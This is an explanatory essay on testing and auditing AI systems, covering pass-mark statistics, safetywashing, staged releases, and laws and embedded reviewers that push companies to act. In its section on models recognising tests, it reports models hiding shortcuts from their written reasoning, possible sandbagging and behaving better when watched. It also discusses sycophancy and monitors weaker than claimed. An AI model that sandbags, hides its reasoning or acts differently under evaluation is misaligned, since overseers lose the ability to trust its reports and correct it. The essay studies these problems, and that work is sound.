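| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 10,000 |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1,000 |
| 300,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 100 |

A company could truthfully announce that its assistant had passed all 3,000 trials while the assistant was endorsing 10,000 harmful plans a day. The true number could also be far lower, even zero, because 10,000 is only the highest number that the result doesn't rule out.

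Those figures assume that every conversation resembles the test cases, but most people who use an assistant aren't planning anything harmful. If one conversation in 200 involves a harmful plan, 10 million conversations a day include 50,000 in which the assistant could fail this way. A limit of 0.1% then allows 50 failures a day, or about 18,000 a year. The company has to know how common such conversations are to work out how many failures a pass would allow. It should also check whether its test cases are harder or easier than real conversations, because the limit only applies to conversations like those in the test.

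The trials also have to be independent. A developer could easily reach 300,000 trials by running 3,000 cases 100 times each, but if the assistant gives nearly the same reply to a case every time, the repeats add very little information. The test still covers only 3,000 situations, so the limit for new situations stays near 1 in 1,000 rather than falling to 1 in 100,000.

### The pass mark and the person who decides

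A rule of no failures in 3,000 trials can hold back good models. A model that fails once in 10,000 cases, when the limit is one in 1,000, would still have about a 26% chance of failing at least once and being held back. If the company instead runs 6,300 trials and allows up to two failures, that model's chance of passing rises from 74% to 97%, while a model that fails once in 1,000 cases still has only a 5% chance of passing.

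Statistics can't show whether 0.1% is an acceptable rate. Rismani and colleagues found that many published measures come with little guidance on where to set a threshold, so the company will usually have to choose one and defend it. It could estimate how many people each day would act on the assistant's encouragement and how badly they'd be hurt. It could also give the same messages to experienced advice-line volunteers and measure how often the volunteers fail.

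If a team tests enough versions of a model, one can meet any pass mark by luck. Suppose it tests ten versions of the assistant, each of which fails once in 1,000 cases on average and has a 5% chance of passing. The chance that at least one passes is about 40%. If the team ships that one and reports only its result, readers will see a model that passed a strict test. The team should use fresh cases for each version, report how many versions it tried, and require more trials when it has tried several.

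Before anyone sees the results, the company should also name the person who will decide. The head of model behaviour might sign the result, and only the chief executive could overrule it, giving reasons in writing. Otherwise a failed test shortly before launch will probably lead to a meeting about whether the test was fair. Sometimes it will be unfair, for example because several cases were broken. The rules should therefore say in advance how to remove a bad case, and whoever decides to remove one shouldn't know how the model answered it.

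### A better score may only mean a more capable model

A company whose new model scores higher on a safety test may present this as the result of its safety work, when the model has only become more capable overall. Ren and colleagues call this safetywashing. For each of 26 chat models, they combined the results of about a dozen tests of general abilities, such as mathematics and reasoning, into a single score. They then checked how closely this score matched the models' ranking on various safety tests.

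| Safety test | What a high score means | Correlation with general ability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | The model recognises everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | It avoids common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | It gives answers that people would prefer | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Its decisions differ little between groups | 33.2% |
| Sycophancy | It doesn't just repeat the user's preferred answer | −66.8% |

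Models' scores on ETHICS correlated with their general ability about as strongly as scores on the maths sections of two rival American university entrance exams correlate with each other (81.5%).

Sycophancy went the other way, with more capable models more likely to give users the answer they wanted. A developer that relied on general progress in capability to reduce flattery would have made it worse. Ren and colleagues suggest that tests of moral knowledge may track ability more closely than tests of how models behave, though they warn against assuming this without measuring it. If the flattery test asked the assistant to choose the most responsible of four replies to the man with epilepsy, a capable model would get it right every time, but it might still congratulate him when he himself asked.

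These results come from models current in 2024. Developers have since trained their models to flatter less, so the correlation for sycophancy may have changed. More recent results suggest that more capable models don't score higher on every safety test. On OpenAI's test of its Model Spec, for example, GPT-5.4 Thinking did slightly worse than the older GPT-5 Thinking.

An improvement can still be useful when the safety score correlates highly with ability. If a more capable model identifies two medicines that are dangerous together, the person taking them is safer. The correlation matters when a company claims credit for its safety work, or cuts that work because the scores are rising anyway. Ren and colleagues recommend that anyone who publishes a safety test also publish its correlation with ability. A low correlation wouldn't prove that the flattery test was good, because random scores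 would also have a low correlation with ability.

### When the model recognises the test

A model that can tell a test from ordinary use may behave better during the test. OpenAI describes an experiment by Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception. Apollo gave GPT-5.5 tests in which the model understood that a high score might lead its developer to remove some of its knowledge or block its release. A model could try to avoid this by answering badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging.

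GPT-5.5 answered almost every question correctly, so it didn't appear to sandbag. But in 52% of these trials, its written reasoning contained moderate or stronger signs that it knew someone was testing its alignment, compared with 0% in trials without the threat. The result may mean that GPT-5.5 doesn't sandbag, or only that it doesn't sandbag when it suspects a test. The newer GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of knowing that it was being evaluated, according to OpenAI's system card, which Mowshowitz quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026). Developers now routinely consider this question. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), for instance, has a section on evaluation awareness and deliberate underperformance in its assessment of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks.

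An assistant could easily recognise a test of flattery. A stranger with no previous conversations who sets out a dangerous plan in three neat sentences and asks for approval doesn't sound much like a real user. Cases adapted from real conversations should be harder to spot. The company can also compare its test results with what happens after release. If the assistant fails in 0.05% of tests but 0.5% of similar real conversations, it may be recognising the tests, or the test cases may be too easy. Either way, the company shouldn't rely on the test.

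Reading a model's reasoning is one of the best ways to tell that it has recognised a test, but developers can ruin this method by accident. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was mistakenly applied to the model's written reasoning. The number of shortcuts that the model discussed openly fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Anyone who counted only the shortcuts it discussed would have thought that the model was behaving much better.

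The same thing could happen with flattery. Suppose the assistant's reasoning sometimes includes a remark that the user seems to want praise, and the company trains it to stop writing such remarks. The remarks will become rarer whether or not the assistant flatters less, and the company will have lost a useful warning. The company would do better to grade only what the assistant tells the user, so that it can still learn from reading the reasoning. Google gives this training run as an example of why it doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

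### What published results leave out

Outsiders can't spot most of these mistakes unless the company explains how it ran the test. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, reviewed the chemical and biological tests in three reports from spring 2025, on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. They used STREAM, a checklist of what readers need to know to judge such a test.

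All three reports left out seven items on the checklist. None gave an example question, a full account of how the testers tried to get the best performance out of the model, or a specific result that would have disproved the company's conclusion. One of Anthropic's tests had 33 private questions on biological weapons. Without an example, readers couldn't tell whether the questions required planning or just recalling facts.

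On a virology test, the question format affected whether OpenAI's o3 appeared better than the older o1. OpenAI used a version in which the model picks a single correct answer, and reported that both models scored 59%, which suggested that o3 was no better at solving laboratory problems. On a harder version, where the model has to find all the correct answers, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. The easier version may have hidden the improvement because both models were already near the highest score it could measure. OpenAI may have chosen it in good faith, since the test's creators only published their recommendation to use the harder version after OpenAI's report came out.

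Google DeepMind's report compared Gemini 2.5 Pro with earlier Gemini models but not with people. When Reed and colleagues added human experts' scores, the model beat the experts on three of the six tests and plausibly matched them on the others. Readers of the original report could see that the model had improved, but not that it was already about as good as the experts on these tests.

These were among the most detailed reports available, and the companies wrote them before STREAM existed. Of the 23 items that Reed and colleagues counted, 16 were fully or partly met by at least one report, so companies could improve a good deal by copying one another. For the flattery test, a company could publish its definition of a failure, one example case, the number of cases and their source, how well the graders agreed, how many versions it tested, and what result would have stopped the launch. This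 would fit on two pages and wouldn't reveal the other cases.

### Releasing in stages

No set of test cases will cover everything users say, so the company should release the new version to a small share of users first. If 1% of users get it, it will have 100,000 conversations a day. If one in 200 of those involves a harmful plan, as assumed earlier, the company would have 500 real cases a day and 3,000 within a week.

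Utah is doing something similar with an AI that prescribes acne treatments. Nolla Health's app chooses from a short list of approved creams and gels, based on photographs of the patient's face and answers to medical questions. It can't prescribe pills, and it doesn't treat children or severe acne. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes three stages. A doctor approves every prescription for the first 100 patients. In the next stage, covering 500 patients, the app issues prescriptions by itself and a doctor reviews them daily. After that, doctors check a sample every week.

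The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* gives a different version, in which two doctors independently approve every prescription in the first stage and later reviews are less frequent. The office's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) makes the company's safety protocol part of the contract. All parties must sign any change to the protocol, so the company can't quietly lower a pass mark it is about to miss.

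The state's requirements are much more specific than a promise to use AI responsibly in healthcare. Before the app can move beyond full review, in which doctors check every prescription, doctors must have agreed with the AI at least 95% of the time across hundreds of cases. The app also mustn't have missed a single "hard stop", a condition such as pregnancy that should make it block the prescription or refer the patient to a doctor. After a severe adverse event, a data breach or a critical failure, the company must tell the state within 24 hours, and doctors go back to reviewing every prescription. The company can suggest benchmarks, but state officials have to approve them.

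The numbers are still small. Suppose the app sees 300 patients, and 30 of them have a condition that should trigger a hard stop. If it catches all 30, the 95% upper limit on the share it misses is nearly 10%. The other 270 patients don't count toward this estimate because none of them needed a hard stop.

Agreement with doctors is also an imperfect measure. Nolla Health reports that clinicians agreed with more than 96% of its recommendations, just above the pass mark, but this doesn't show whether the patients' skin improved. Doctors who see the AI's choice before making their own may also approve it too readily. A better test would have doctors choose a treatment before seeing the AI's choice, and researchers follow the patients for several months.

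Utah has stricter pass marks for Legion Health, whose AI renews prescriptions for some psychiatric medicines. According to the Utah Department of Commerce, doctors check the first 250 decisions before the prescriptions go to the pharmacy, and must agree with more than 98% of them. They check the next 1,000 afterwards, and must agree with more than 99%. An AI with a true agreement rate of 97% would have about a 13% chance of passing the first check and almost no chance of passing the second. But patients would already have received the prescriptions by the time it failed the second check.

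An overall total can also hide a group that has had little or no testing. In a third pilot, Doctronic's AI renews nearly 200 common medicines. Under the original rule, it qualified for less supervision after 250 prescriptions in total, which could have been 240 for blood pressure and ten for everything else. The state now requires 250 prescriptions for each group of medicines. A test of flattery also needs a minimum for each group, since 3,000 trials without flattery might include only 40 in Spanish.

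In April 2026, Utah's medical licensing board strongly recommended suspending the Doctronic pilot, according to Hooper Lundy's *Utah Medical Board Challenges State's Regulatory Sandbox Program*. State officials declined in the Utah Department of Commerce's *Medical Board Doctronic Response* (2026), but kept the power to change or cancel the pilot if it missed its safety benchmarks. They also noted that the board's role is advisory, which puts it in much the same position as ethics staff at a technology company. Officials may have been right to continue, since people also suffer when they can't get their prescriptions renewed.

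### Monitoring and withdrawal

After release, a company can miss a problem because it counts the wrong events. Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans...* (2026) reports Waymo's analysis of more than 270 million miles driven by its driverless cars by June 2026, which found that they were in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. California still barred the cars from freeways on 11 November, because several had entered a construction closure and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars holding back traffic.

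Waymo says these incidents caused no collisions or injuries, so they would have added nothing to the injury-crash rate. The rate is also an average over all the roads the cars use. If freeway construction zones made up one mile in 10,000, the cars could mishandle every one and the average would hardly change. The 82% figure may be accurate, and is good evidence that the cars are safer than human drivers overall. But Waymo also needs to count the times its cars enter closed roads or ignore police, because those counts can reveal a dangerous fault before anyone gets hurt.

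An assistant's developer has the same problem if it counts only complaints and reported injuries. Users rarely complain about praise, and the man with epilepsy may have his seizure weeks later without connecting it to the conversation. The developer should regularly grade a random sample of conversations in which users describe a risky plan, while protecting their privacy.

The company also needs to decide in advance how many failures would make it withdraw the new version. Suppose it grades 3,500 conversations a week, all involving harmful plans. If the assistant fails at the limit of 0.1%, the company should expect three or four failures a week. With a trigger of nine failures, it would have a false alarm in about 1% of weeks, or roughly once every two years. If the true rate rose to 0.5%, there would be nine or more failures in about 99% of weeks. A trigger of four would catch smaller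 changes, but it would cause so many false alarms that staff would learn to ignore them.

If a failure is as serious as the assistant encouraging someone to kill himself, the company should act on the first case rather than wait for nine, as Utah does with a severe adverse event. A company can also withdraw a version without switching everything off. After the California ban, Waymo paused driverless freeway rides across the country but kept its cars running on city streets. An assistant's developer could restore the previous version, or switch off a single feature if most of the failures involved it. The developer should practise this before the launch so that its staff know how to bring back the old version when the trigger is reached.

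### Values that can't be measured

*Metaethical perspectives on 'benchmarking' AI ethics* (LaCroix and Luccioni, 2025) argues that nobody can build a test of whether an AI system is ethical. It criticises researchers who use moral dilemmas as test questions. In one dilemma, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless you divert it onto a track where it will kill one. In another, you can save the five only by pushing a man into its path. Someone who cares only about the number of deaths would act both times. A follower of Kant might divert the trolley but would refuse to push the man, because that uses him as a mere tool. Writing an answer key means taking sides, but philosophers invented these dilemmas to bring out such disagreements rather than settle them.

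LaCroix and Luccioni think that researchers should talk about values rather than ethics, because they then have to state which values they mean and whose they are. That seems right, and it's a good objection to any company that announces its model is 94% ethical. But it doesn't rule out the test of flattery, which would show only whether the assistant encourages plans that the company has described in advance. Followers of Kant and people who judge a choice by how many deaths it causes can agree that the assistant shouldn't congratulate the man with epilepsy, but they may disagree about a terminally ill woman who wants to stop her treatment. The company should leave such cases out of the pass mark, or publish the answer it has chosen so that people can object to it.

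Dignity is harder to test. Suppose a care home uses an assistant to talk to people with dementia. Its developer could count how often the assistant uses a resident's preferred name, or how often it talks to a nurse about her as if she weren't there. Both counts are useful, but an assistant could do well on both and still treat her like a child. A good score might even do harm if managers took it to mean that they had dealt with dignity.

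The developer could instead ask a panel of residents and relatives to read 50 conversations before each release, and agree not to launch if more than a third of the panel objects. The votes would measure the panel's opinion rather than dignity itself, and a different panel might vote differently. But outsiders could tell whether the panel had met, how it had voted and whether the developer had kept to the agreement.

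Some ethical objections are to using a product at all, however it behaves. More testing could make pretrial risk scores more accurate, but it wouldn't answer Ochigame's objection to courts using them.

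## What makes companies fix what tests find

A company can run a good test, see its product fail and release it anyway. The invented dictation company did this after its analyst measured the problem for Glaswegians. It postponed the fix until the autumn and then forgot about it. Outsiders have tried to make companies act on test results by publishing the results, passing laws and getting reviewers inside the companies.

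### Naming the companies

In May 2017, Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested three programs that guess from a photograph whether someone is male or female. The programs came from Microsoft, IBM and Megvii, the Chinese company that makes Face++, and all three had their highest error rates on darker-skinned women. Munn presents this study as an alternative to ethical principles. In December 2017, Buolamwini and Gebru sent the companies their paper with the company names removed. The names became public about seven weeks later.

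For *Actionable Auditing* (2019), Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test in August 2018 and added Amazon and Kairos. The gap in the table is the difference, in percentage points, between the highest and lowest error rates among four groups: darker-skinned women, darker-skinned men, lighter-skinned women and lighter-skinned men.

| Company | Overall error, May 2017 | Overall error, August 2018 | Gap, May 2017 | Gap, August 2018 |
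|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 6.2% | 0.5% | 20.8 | 1.5 |
| IBM | 12.1% | 4.4% | 34.4 | 16.7 |
| Megvii | 9.9% | 1.6% | 33.7 | 3.6 |
| Amazon | Not tested | 8.7% | Not tested | 31.4 |
| Kairos | Not tested | 6.6% | Not tested | 22.5 |

IBM released a new version 66 days after it received the paper, Microsoft after 189 days and Megvii after 190. In August 2018, Amazon's program still misclassified 31% of darker-skinned women and no lighter-skinned men.

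In 2018, Amazon and Kairos had error rates similar to those of the other three companies before the audit, which suggests that being named in it made a difference. But nobody had tested Amazon or Kairos in 2017, so they may have started with much higher error rates and improved too.

The companies also had a commercial reason to fix this problem. About 46% of the faces in the test were darker-skinned, so fixing the errors on them greatly reduced the overall error rate. At the dictation company, Glaswegians were only 2% of users, so fixing their errors would hardly have changed the overall error rate. The audit also named competitors together, so once IBM had improved its product, the other two looked worse the longer they waited.

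IBM also built its own copy of the test and published the result. It reported an error rate of 3.46% for darker-skinned women, while Raji and Buolamwini found 16.97%. IBM had counted only the photographs on which its program was at least 99% confident. Anyone who relied on IBM's figure would have thought the problem was nearly solved.

The repair was also narrow. In 2019 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology tested 189 programs on a different task, checking whether two photographs show the same person. Depending on the program, false matches were 10 to 100 times more common for Asian and African American faces than for white ones. IBM also tried to make its data more diverse by using Flickr photographs of people who had never agreed to be in a facial recognition dataset.

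Talk about ethics increased at the same time. Microsoft set up an AI ethics committee in March 2018, and IBM published its principles for trust and transparency that May. IBM had already released its improved program in February, so its principles can't have caused that repair. More probably, the audit or the embarrassment it caused led to both the repair and the principles.

In June 2020, after U.S. protests against racism, IBM left the facial recognition market, Amazon paused police use of its program for at least a year, and Microsoft said it wouldn't sell the technology to police until there was a federal law on its use. The protests were probably the main reason. But civil rights groups and Kamala Harris, then a senator, had cited the audit in letters about police use of the technology, so its figures were already part of the debate.

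### Responses to tests of today's models

Researchers at Harvard's Belfer Center looked for the same kind of response to tests of the most capable AI models. Their study, *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published in November 2026, covers 449 reports released by government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations between March 2023 and August 2026. The researchers classified 211 of the reports' 1,120 distinct findings as adverse, meaning that each concerned an identifiable model or developer and described something that might be a credible safety hazard by the standards of developers' own safety frameworks.

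Of these, 179 met the study's preset criteria for significant risk. For 154 of the 179, or 86.0%, the researchers found no specific and proportionate response that the company had publicly documented. A response counted only if the company described a particular measure, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access, and explicitly linked it to the finding.

That definition is strict, and companies may have left fewer than 86% of the problems unfixed. If they quietly fixed 60 of the 154, the share left unfixed would be 53%, and if they fixed 120, it would be 19%. Companies have good reasons to keep quiet. A developer that explains how it blocked an attack may help the next attacker, and one that had already found the fault in its own tests has no reason to credit an outsider.

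Megvii shows how large the effect can be. IBM and Microsoft mentioned the audit when they announced their new versions, so their repairs would probably have counted. Megvii seemed the least responsive of the three, at least in English, and might well have been counted as not responding. Yet its error rate fell the most in percentage points, from 9.9% to 1.6%.

The figure could also be too low. Some of the 25 documented responses may not have worked, since a determined user can get round a new safeguard the day after a company announces it. Companies had also had only about three months to respond to findings from August 2026 when the study came out.

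The best way to find out would be to rerun the tests, as Raji and Buolamwini did. Researchers could choose 50 of the 154 findings at random and check whether each fault remains in the developer's current models. If 40 of the faults were gone, most of the apparent neglect would be a failure to report fixes, although some faults might have disappeared because of general progress rather than deliberate repair.

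The 86% figure means that the public usually can't tell whether a company acted. The researchers also found that policymakers had taken up only 40 of the 211 adverse findings, and that just one of those cases involved binding action.

### New York's hiring audits

The law can require a response. In July 2023 New York City became the first place in the world to require bias audits of commercial hiring software. Local Law 144 requires employers who use certain automated tools to hire an independent auditor every year, post the results online and tell applicants about the tool. The auditor compares how often the tool selects people of different sexes and ethnic groups. Fines run from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day.

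For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers as a keen applicant might, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer. They and the researchers found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. Of the 267 employers then advertising jobs in New York, 14 had posted an audit.

The study couldn't show that nearly all employers were breaking the law, because the law applies only if an employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule human judgement. Suppose two employers buy the same program. One ranks applicants purely by its score, while the other treats the score as one of five equal factors. Only the first has to publish an audit. Employers decide for themselves whether the law covers how they use the tool, and 23 of the 26 who answered the researchers' questions said that it didn't apply to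 them.

The published results look suspiciously good. Of the 386 comparisons between groups in the reports, only nine fell below the 80% set by the four-fifths rule. Yet auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many of the tools on the market, perhaps most, break this rule. Several said that clients had paid for an audit and then not posted it. One employer posted a report with results below 80% in two categories, then took it down before the study began. It may have done so because it stopped using the tool, but it didn't answer the researchers' questions.

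An employer with a bad audit result has good reason to hide it. Local Law 144 sets no pass mark, so the employer could publish the result, keep using the tool and still comply. But a rejected applicant could use the published result as evidence in a discrimination case, which might cost the employer far more than the fine for breaking the law. An employer that audits honestly and publishes can therefore end up worse off than one that never audits.

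The city also did little to check compliance. New York's State Comptroller audited the enforcement of the law from July 2023 to June 2025 and called it "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The auditors made test calls to the city's hotline, and 75% never reached the department in charge. That department had found one problem in the audits posted by 32 companies, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 possible problems in the same audits.

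The department agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations and has since become more active. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the department has a new commissioner and more money and staff, and advises companies to list their automated hiring tools now. But even perfect enforcement would only ensure that employers publish their audit results. *Null Compliance* suggests applying the law to any system that scores or ranks applicants, however the employer says it uses the score, and publishing all the audits in one place. It also suggests setting a minimum result for every tool, which would at least give employers a reason to repair or replace a tool that fails.

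### When a company's own rules become law

California's Senate Bill 53 took effect at the start of 2026. It requires large AI companies with annual revenue of at least $500 million to publish and follow a framework describing how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, such as help with biological weapons, major cyberattacks and loss of human control (Fortune, 2026).

This can make a company's own promise binding. If a developer's framework says that it will test every new model for hacking ability and add a safeguard above a certain score, skipping the test or the safeguard can now break the law, with a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, a non-profit that monitors AI companies' safety policies, says, "It's totally up to them to choose what the rules are."

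The Midas Project has more than once accused OpenAI of breaking its own rules. The first dispute concerned GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model released in February 2026 and the first that OpenAI rated "High" for hacking ability. The Midas Project said that rating should have triggered safeguards against misalignment under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. OpenAI called this a misreading but accepted that the wording was "ambiguous". According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI argued that the extra safeguards were needed only if the model could also work independently for long periods, which it believed GPT-5.3-Codex couldn't do.

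In *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, which gives the Midas Project's side, Gallagher notes that OpenAI says it has no robust way of measuring this kind of independence. If so, outsiders can't check the judgement that exempted the model. Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, two outside writers on AI safety, thought the wording was unambiguous, but no independent body could settle the question before OpenAI released the model.

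The later, simpler dispute concerns the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which OpenAI published in May 2026 as the California law requires. It covers four dangers: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*, reports that the framework commits OpenAI to giving each new model a risk tier from one to three for each danger, with matching safeguards. Yet the system cards for the GPT-5.6 preview in June, GPT-5.6 in July and GPT-6 Astra in September didn't mention any tiers. The Midas Project says that OpenAI has broken the law at least three times this year.

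OpenAI told Fortune that it was "confident" it had complied. It had assessed the models under its Preparedness Framework and given GPT-6 Astra that framework's highest cyber rating, "critical". It said that the newer document only explains how its existing practices fit legal requirements. That's a reasonable answer on cyberattacks, but the Midas Project points out that the Preparedness Framework has no assessment of loss of control. Outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI assigned the tiers without publishing them or never assigned them, so they don't know whether the problem is a lack of testing or a lack of disclosure.

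California has taken action against OpenAI over the break-ins by its models. Attorney General Rob Bonta opened a formal investigation into the Hugging Face incident in August and served a subpoena at the end of September, according to *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (California Attorney General's Office, 2026). He sued on 15 November. His office alleges in *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) that OpenAI misled and endangered the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring. A court has yet to rule on these allegations, and the lawsuit doesn't by itself settle whether OpenAI followed its framework.

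Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026) reports that, as part of its case, the state accuses OpenAI of making deceptive safety claims. A prosecutor can therefore use a company's talk about safety against it, much as the engineer at the dictation company could point to a published principle. That risk also gives company lawyers a reason to make the next statement vaguer.

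### Who decides whether the rule applies

Similarly, an employer in New York decides whether its hiring tool falls under the law, and a developer in California decides, at least at first, whether its own rule covers a particular model.

xAI's framework, published in August 2025, had an unusually clear rule. If a model lied more than 50% of the time on a test called MASK, xAI wouldn't release it. A week later, according to Gallagher, it released Grok Code Fast 1, which scored 71.9%. xAI explained that this was a coding model, so the limit didn't apply. A later model, Grok 4.1 Thinking, scored 49%. That may be an honest pass, but a score just under the limit is also what we would expect if a company kept adjusting a model until it passed.

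Google promised new safety tests whenever an update brought "a material increase in performance". In February 2026 it released an updated reasoning mode for Gemini 3 that scored 84.6% on a test of abstract reasoning, against 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. When the Midas Project asked about new risk tests, Google first said the tests of the earlier model still applied. It later said it had run additional tests and that they confirmed the model was safe to launch. If it did run them, only the results were missing from the public record, but nobody outside Google could have known that when the model came out.

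A binding rule can also affect what a company finds. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's original policy, said it had put the company under "an enormous amount of pressure" to conclude that its models didn't have the abilities the policy covered. If a test result would force a company to pause, the people reading it have a strong reason to see it as a pass. Karnofsky doesn't think Anthropic made unreasonable decisions under this pressure. But a company with fewer scruples would face the same pressure, and it would grow the more the company stood to lose by pausing.

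Companies can also write weaker rules for themselves. Just before the California law took effect, Anthropic published a separate document to comply with it, rather than using its more detailed Responsible Scaling Policy. Gallagher says that the legal document defines tiers of risk but attaches no binding safeguards to them. So only Anthropic's vaguer promises are legally binding. The Midas Project campaigns for stricter rules, and Anthropic might reasonably reply that it didn't want to risk a fine whenever a detailed promise became obsolete in a fast-moving field. That is also a reason to expect every developer to do the same.

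The fine is too small to change this by itself. When Gallagher wrote, Anthropic's annual revenue was reportedly nearing $20 billion, a rate of $1 million in less than half an hour. A lawsuit or a damaging headline probably matters more.

Dean Ball, a writer on AI policy, argues that the law is right to leave the details to companies because the technology changes too quickly for lawmakers to define the best standards. Gallagher partly agrees, and suggests an arrangement like the one for company accounts. In the United States, an independent body of experts writes the main accounting standards, a government regulator oversees that body, and companies can't write the rules for their own audits. An AI version would need experts who understand the models but don't depend on the developers for their income, and there may not be many of them.

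### Reviewers with inside access

Laws like these mostly leave outsiders to judge a company from what it publishes. In 2026 some developers began letting reviewers see much more.

In October METR published its *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Anthropic had concluded that, as of July, the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low. METR's best guess was that this was right, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. METR called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and wasn't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

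If the risk is low because the models aren't capable enough to do great harm, it will rise as they become more capable, unless the safeguards improve too. A reader who saw only that METR agreed with Anthropic would miss this concern.

With inside access, METR saw examples that Anthropic had left out of the published report. They made METR think that at least one safeguard, the company's monitoring, was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A reviewer who had read only the published report would probably have overestimated the monitoring.

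Anthropic had announced employee-like access for six METR staff five days before that review came out. It compared them to the examiners who work full-time inside large banks. Anthropic can't veto METR's reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators get less access and weaker rights to publish.

Comparing METR to bank examiners is generous, because examiners have legal authority and a bank can't ask them to leave. METR is at Anthropic by invitation. *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists METR's past evaluations and marks those of OpenAI's and Anthropic's models as partnerships with the companies. METR tested models from DeepSeek and Qwen without company involvement, but that kind of testing isn't enough to examine how a company monitors its own agents. An evaluator that needs a company's permission has some reason to avoid annoying it, although METR's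 October review wasn't flattering.

Redactions can also make it much harder for readers to check a conclusion. In November, METR published an assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. It estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, because it might help other developers go faster. That is a serious reason, but readers have to take METR's word for much of the conclusion.

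METR also concluded that Anthropic's August risk report had understated this speed-up. On 10 November, five days after METR's assessment, Anthropic told investors in a securities filing that it had reached its own policy's threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It said it was relying on its expectations for future models, not on what it had observed in current ones. METR's work may have influenced the decision, but the only evidence is the timing. A count based on public attribution can miss cases like this.

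OpenAI made a similar arrangement in mid-November. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations that would work inside the company: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each has an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. With four organisations, one may notice what another misses. But if each looks at a separate part of the company, they may all miss a problem that falls between two of those parts.

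Developers still run most of the evaluations they report. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* traced the 519 evaluations cited in 75 system cards and found that developers had run 68% of them internally. Developers also funded some of the outside organisations that helped evaluate them. Readers should be able to see who paid for an evaluation, although funding from a developer doesn't prove that it is biased.

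### The auditors due by 31 December

The six companies that signed the White House accord in September have now agreed to dates for carrying it out. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reports that each will form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls by 31 December. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027. By then, each company also aims to have an independent board committee meet to review its compliance.

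These commitments are still voluntary. They are easier to check than most, because outsiders will be able to see on 1 January whether each company has hired an auditor. But the auditors have no deadline for finishing, so a company could hire one on time and still have no completed audit nearly a year later.

The companies also don't have to set their minimum standards until a month after they hire the auditors, so at first the auditors may have no agreed standard to check against. The standards are internal, so the companies could set them low. Gallagher makes this objection to audits of safety frameworks in general, because an auditor who checks whether a company followed an easy rule will probably find that it did. The New York law had a similar problem, because it required an independent audit but no particular result.

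Auditors could still be useful. A good one might notice that a company can't say who approved a release, or that its monitoring was off for a month. Auditors will also see the standards being written and could object to weak ones, if the companies let them. It would help to know whether auditors can publish their objections.

### What the arrangements leave out

The table compares the arrangements by what the outsider can see, who controls publication, whether the company has to respond, and who checks the fix.

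| Arrangement | What outsiders can see | Who controls publication | Must the company act? | Who checks the repair? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facial analysis audit | What any customer can | The researchers | No | The researchers, who tested again |
| New York's hiring law | The tool's results for each group, but rarely the model itself | The employer | Not under this law | Next year's auditor, if the employer still uses the tool |
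| California's SB 53 | What the company publishes | Mainly the company | Yes, where its own framework requires it | The state, if it investigates |
| METR at Anthropic | Much of what an employee can | METR, apart from narrow redactions | METR can't compel it | METR, if it looks again |
| OpenAI's embedded assessors | What the agreed scope allows | The assessors, apart from redactions and delays | The assessors can't compel it | The assessors, if the scope allows |
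| White House auditors | Not specified in the commitment | Not specified in the commitment | Voluntary | Possibly a board committee |

The facial analysis researchers had the least access and no power over the companies, but theirs is the only arrangement in the table with measured evidence that products improved. They chose a fault that any customer could measure, named the companies and later checked the products again. A similar approach should work for a chatbot that flatters people or a dictation program that can't transcribe Glaswegian speech. It wouldn't work for weak monitoring of a company's internal agents, because nobody can measure that from a customer account.

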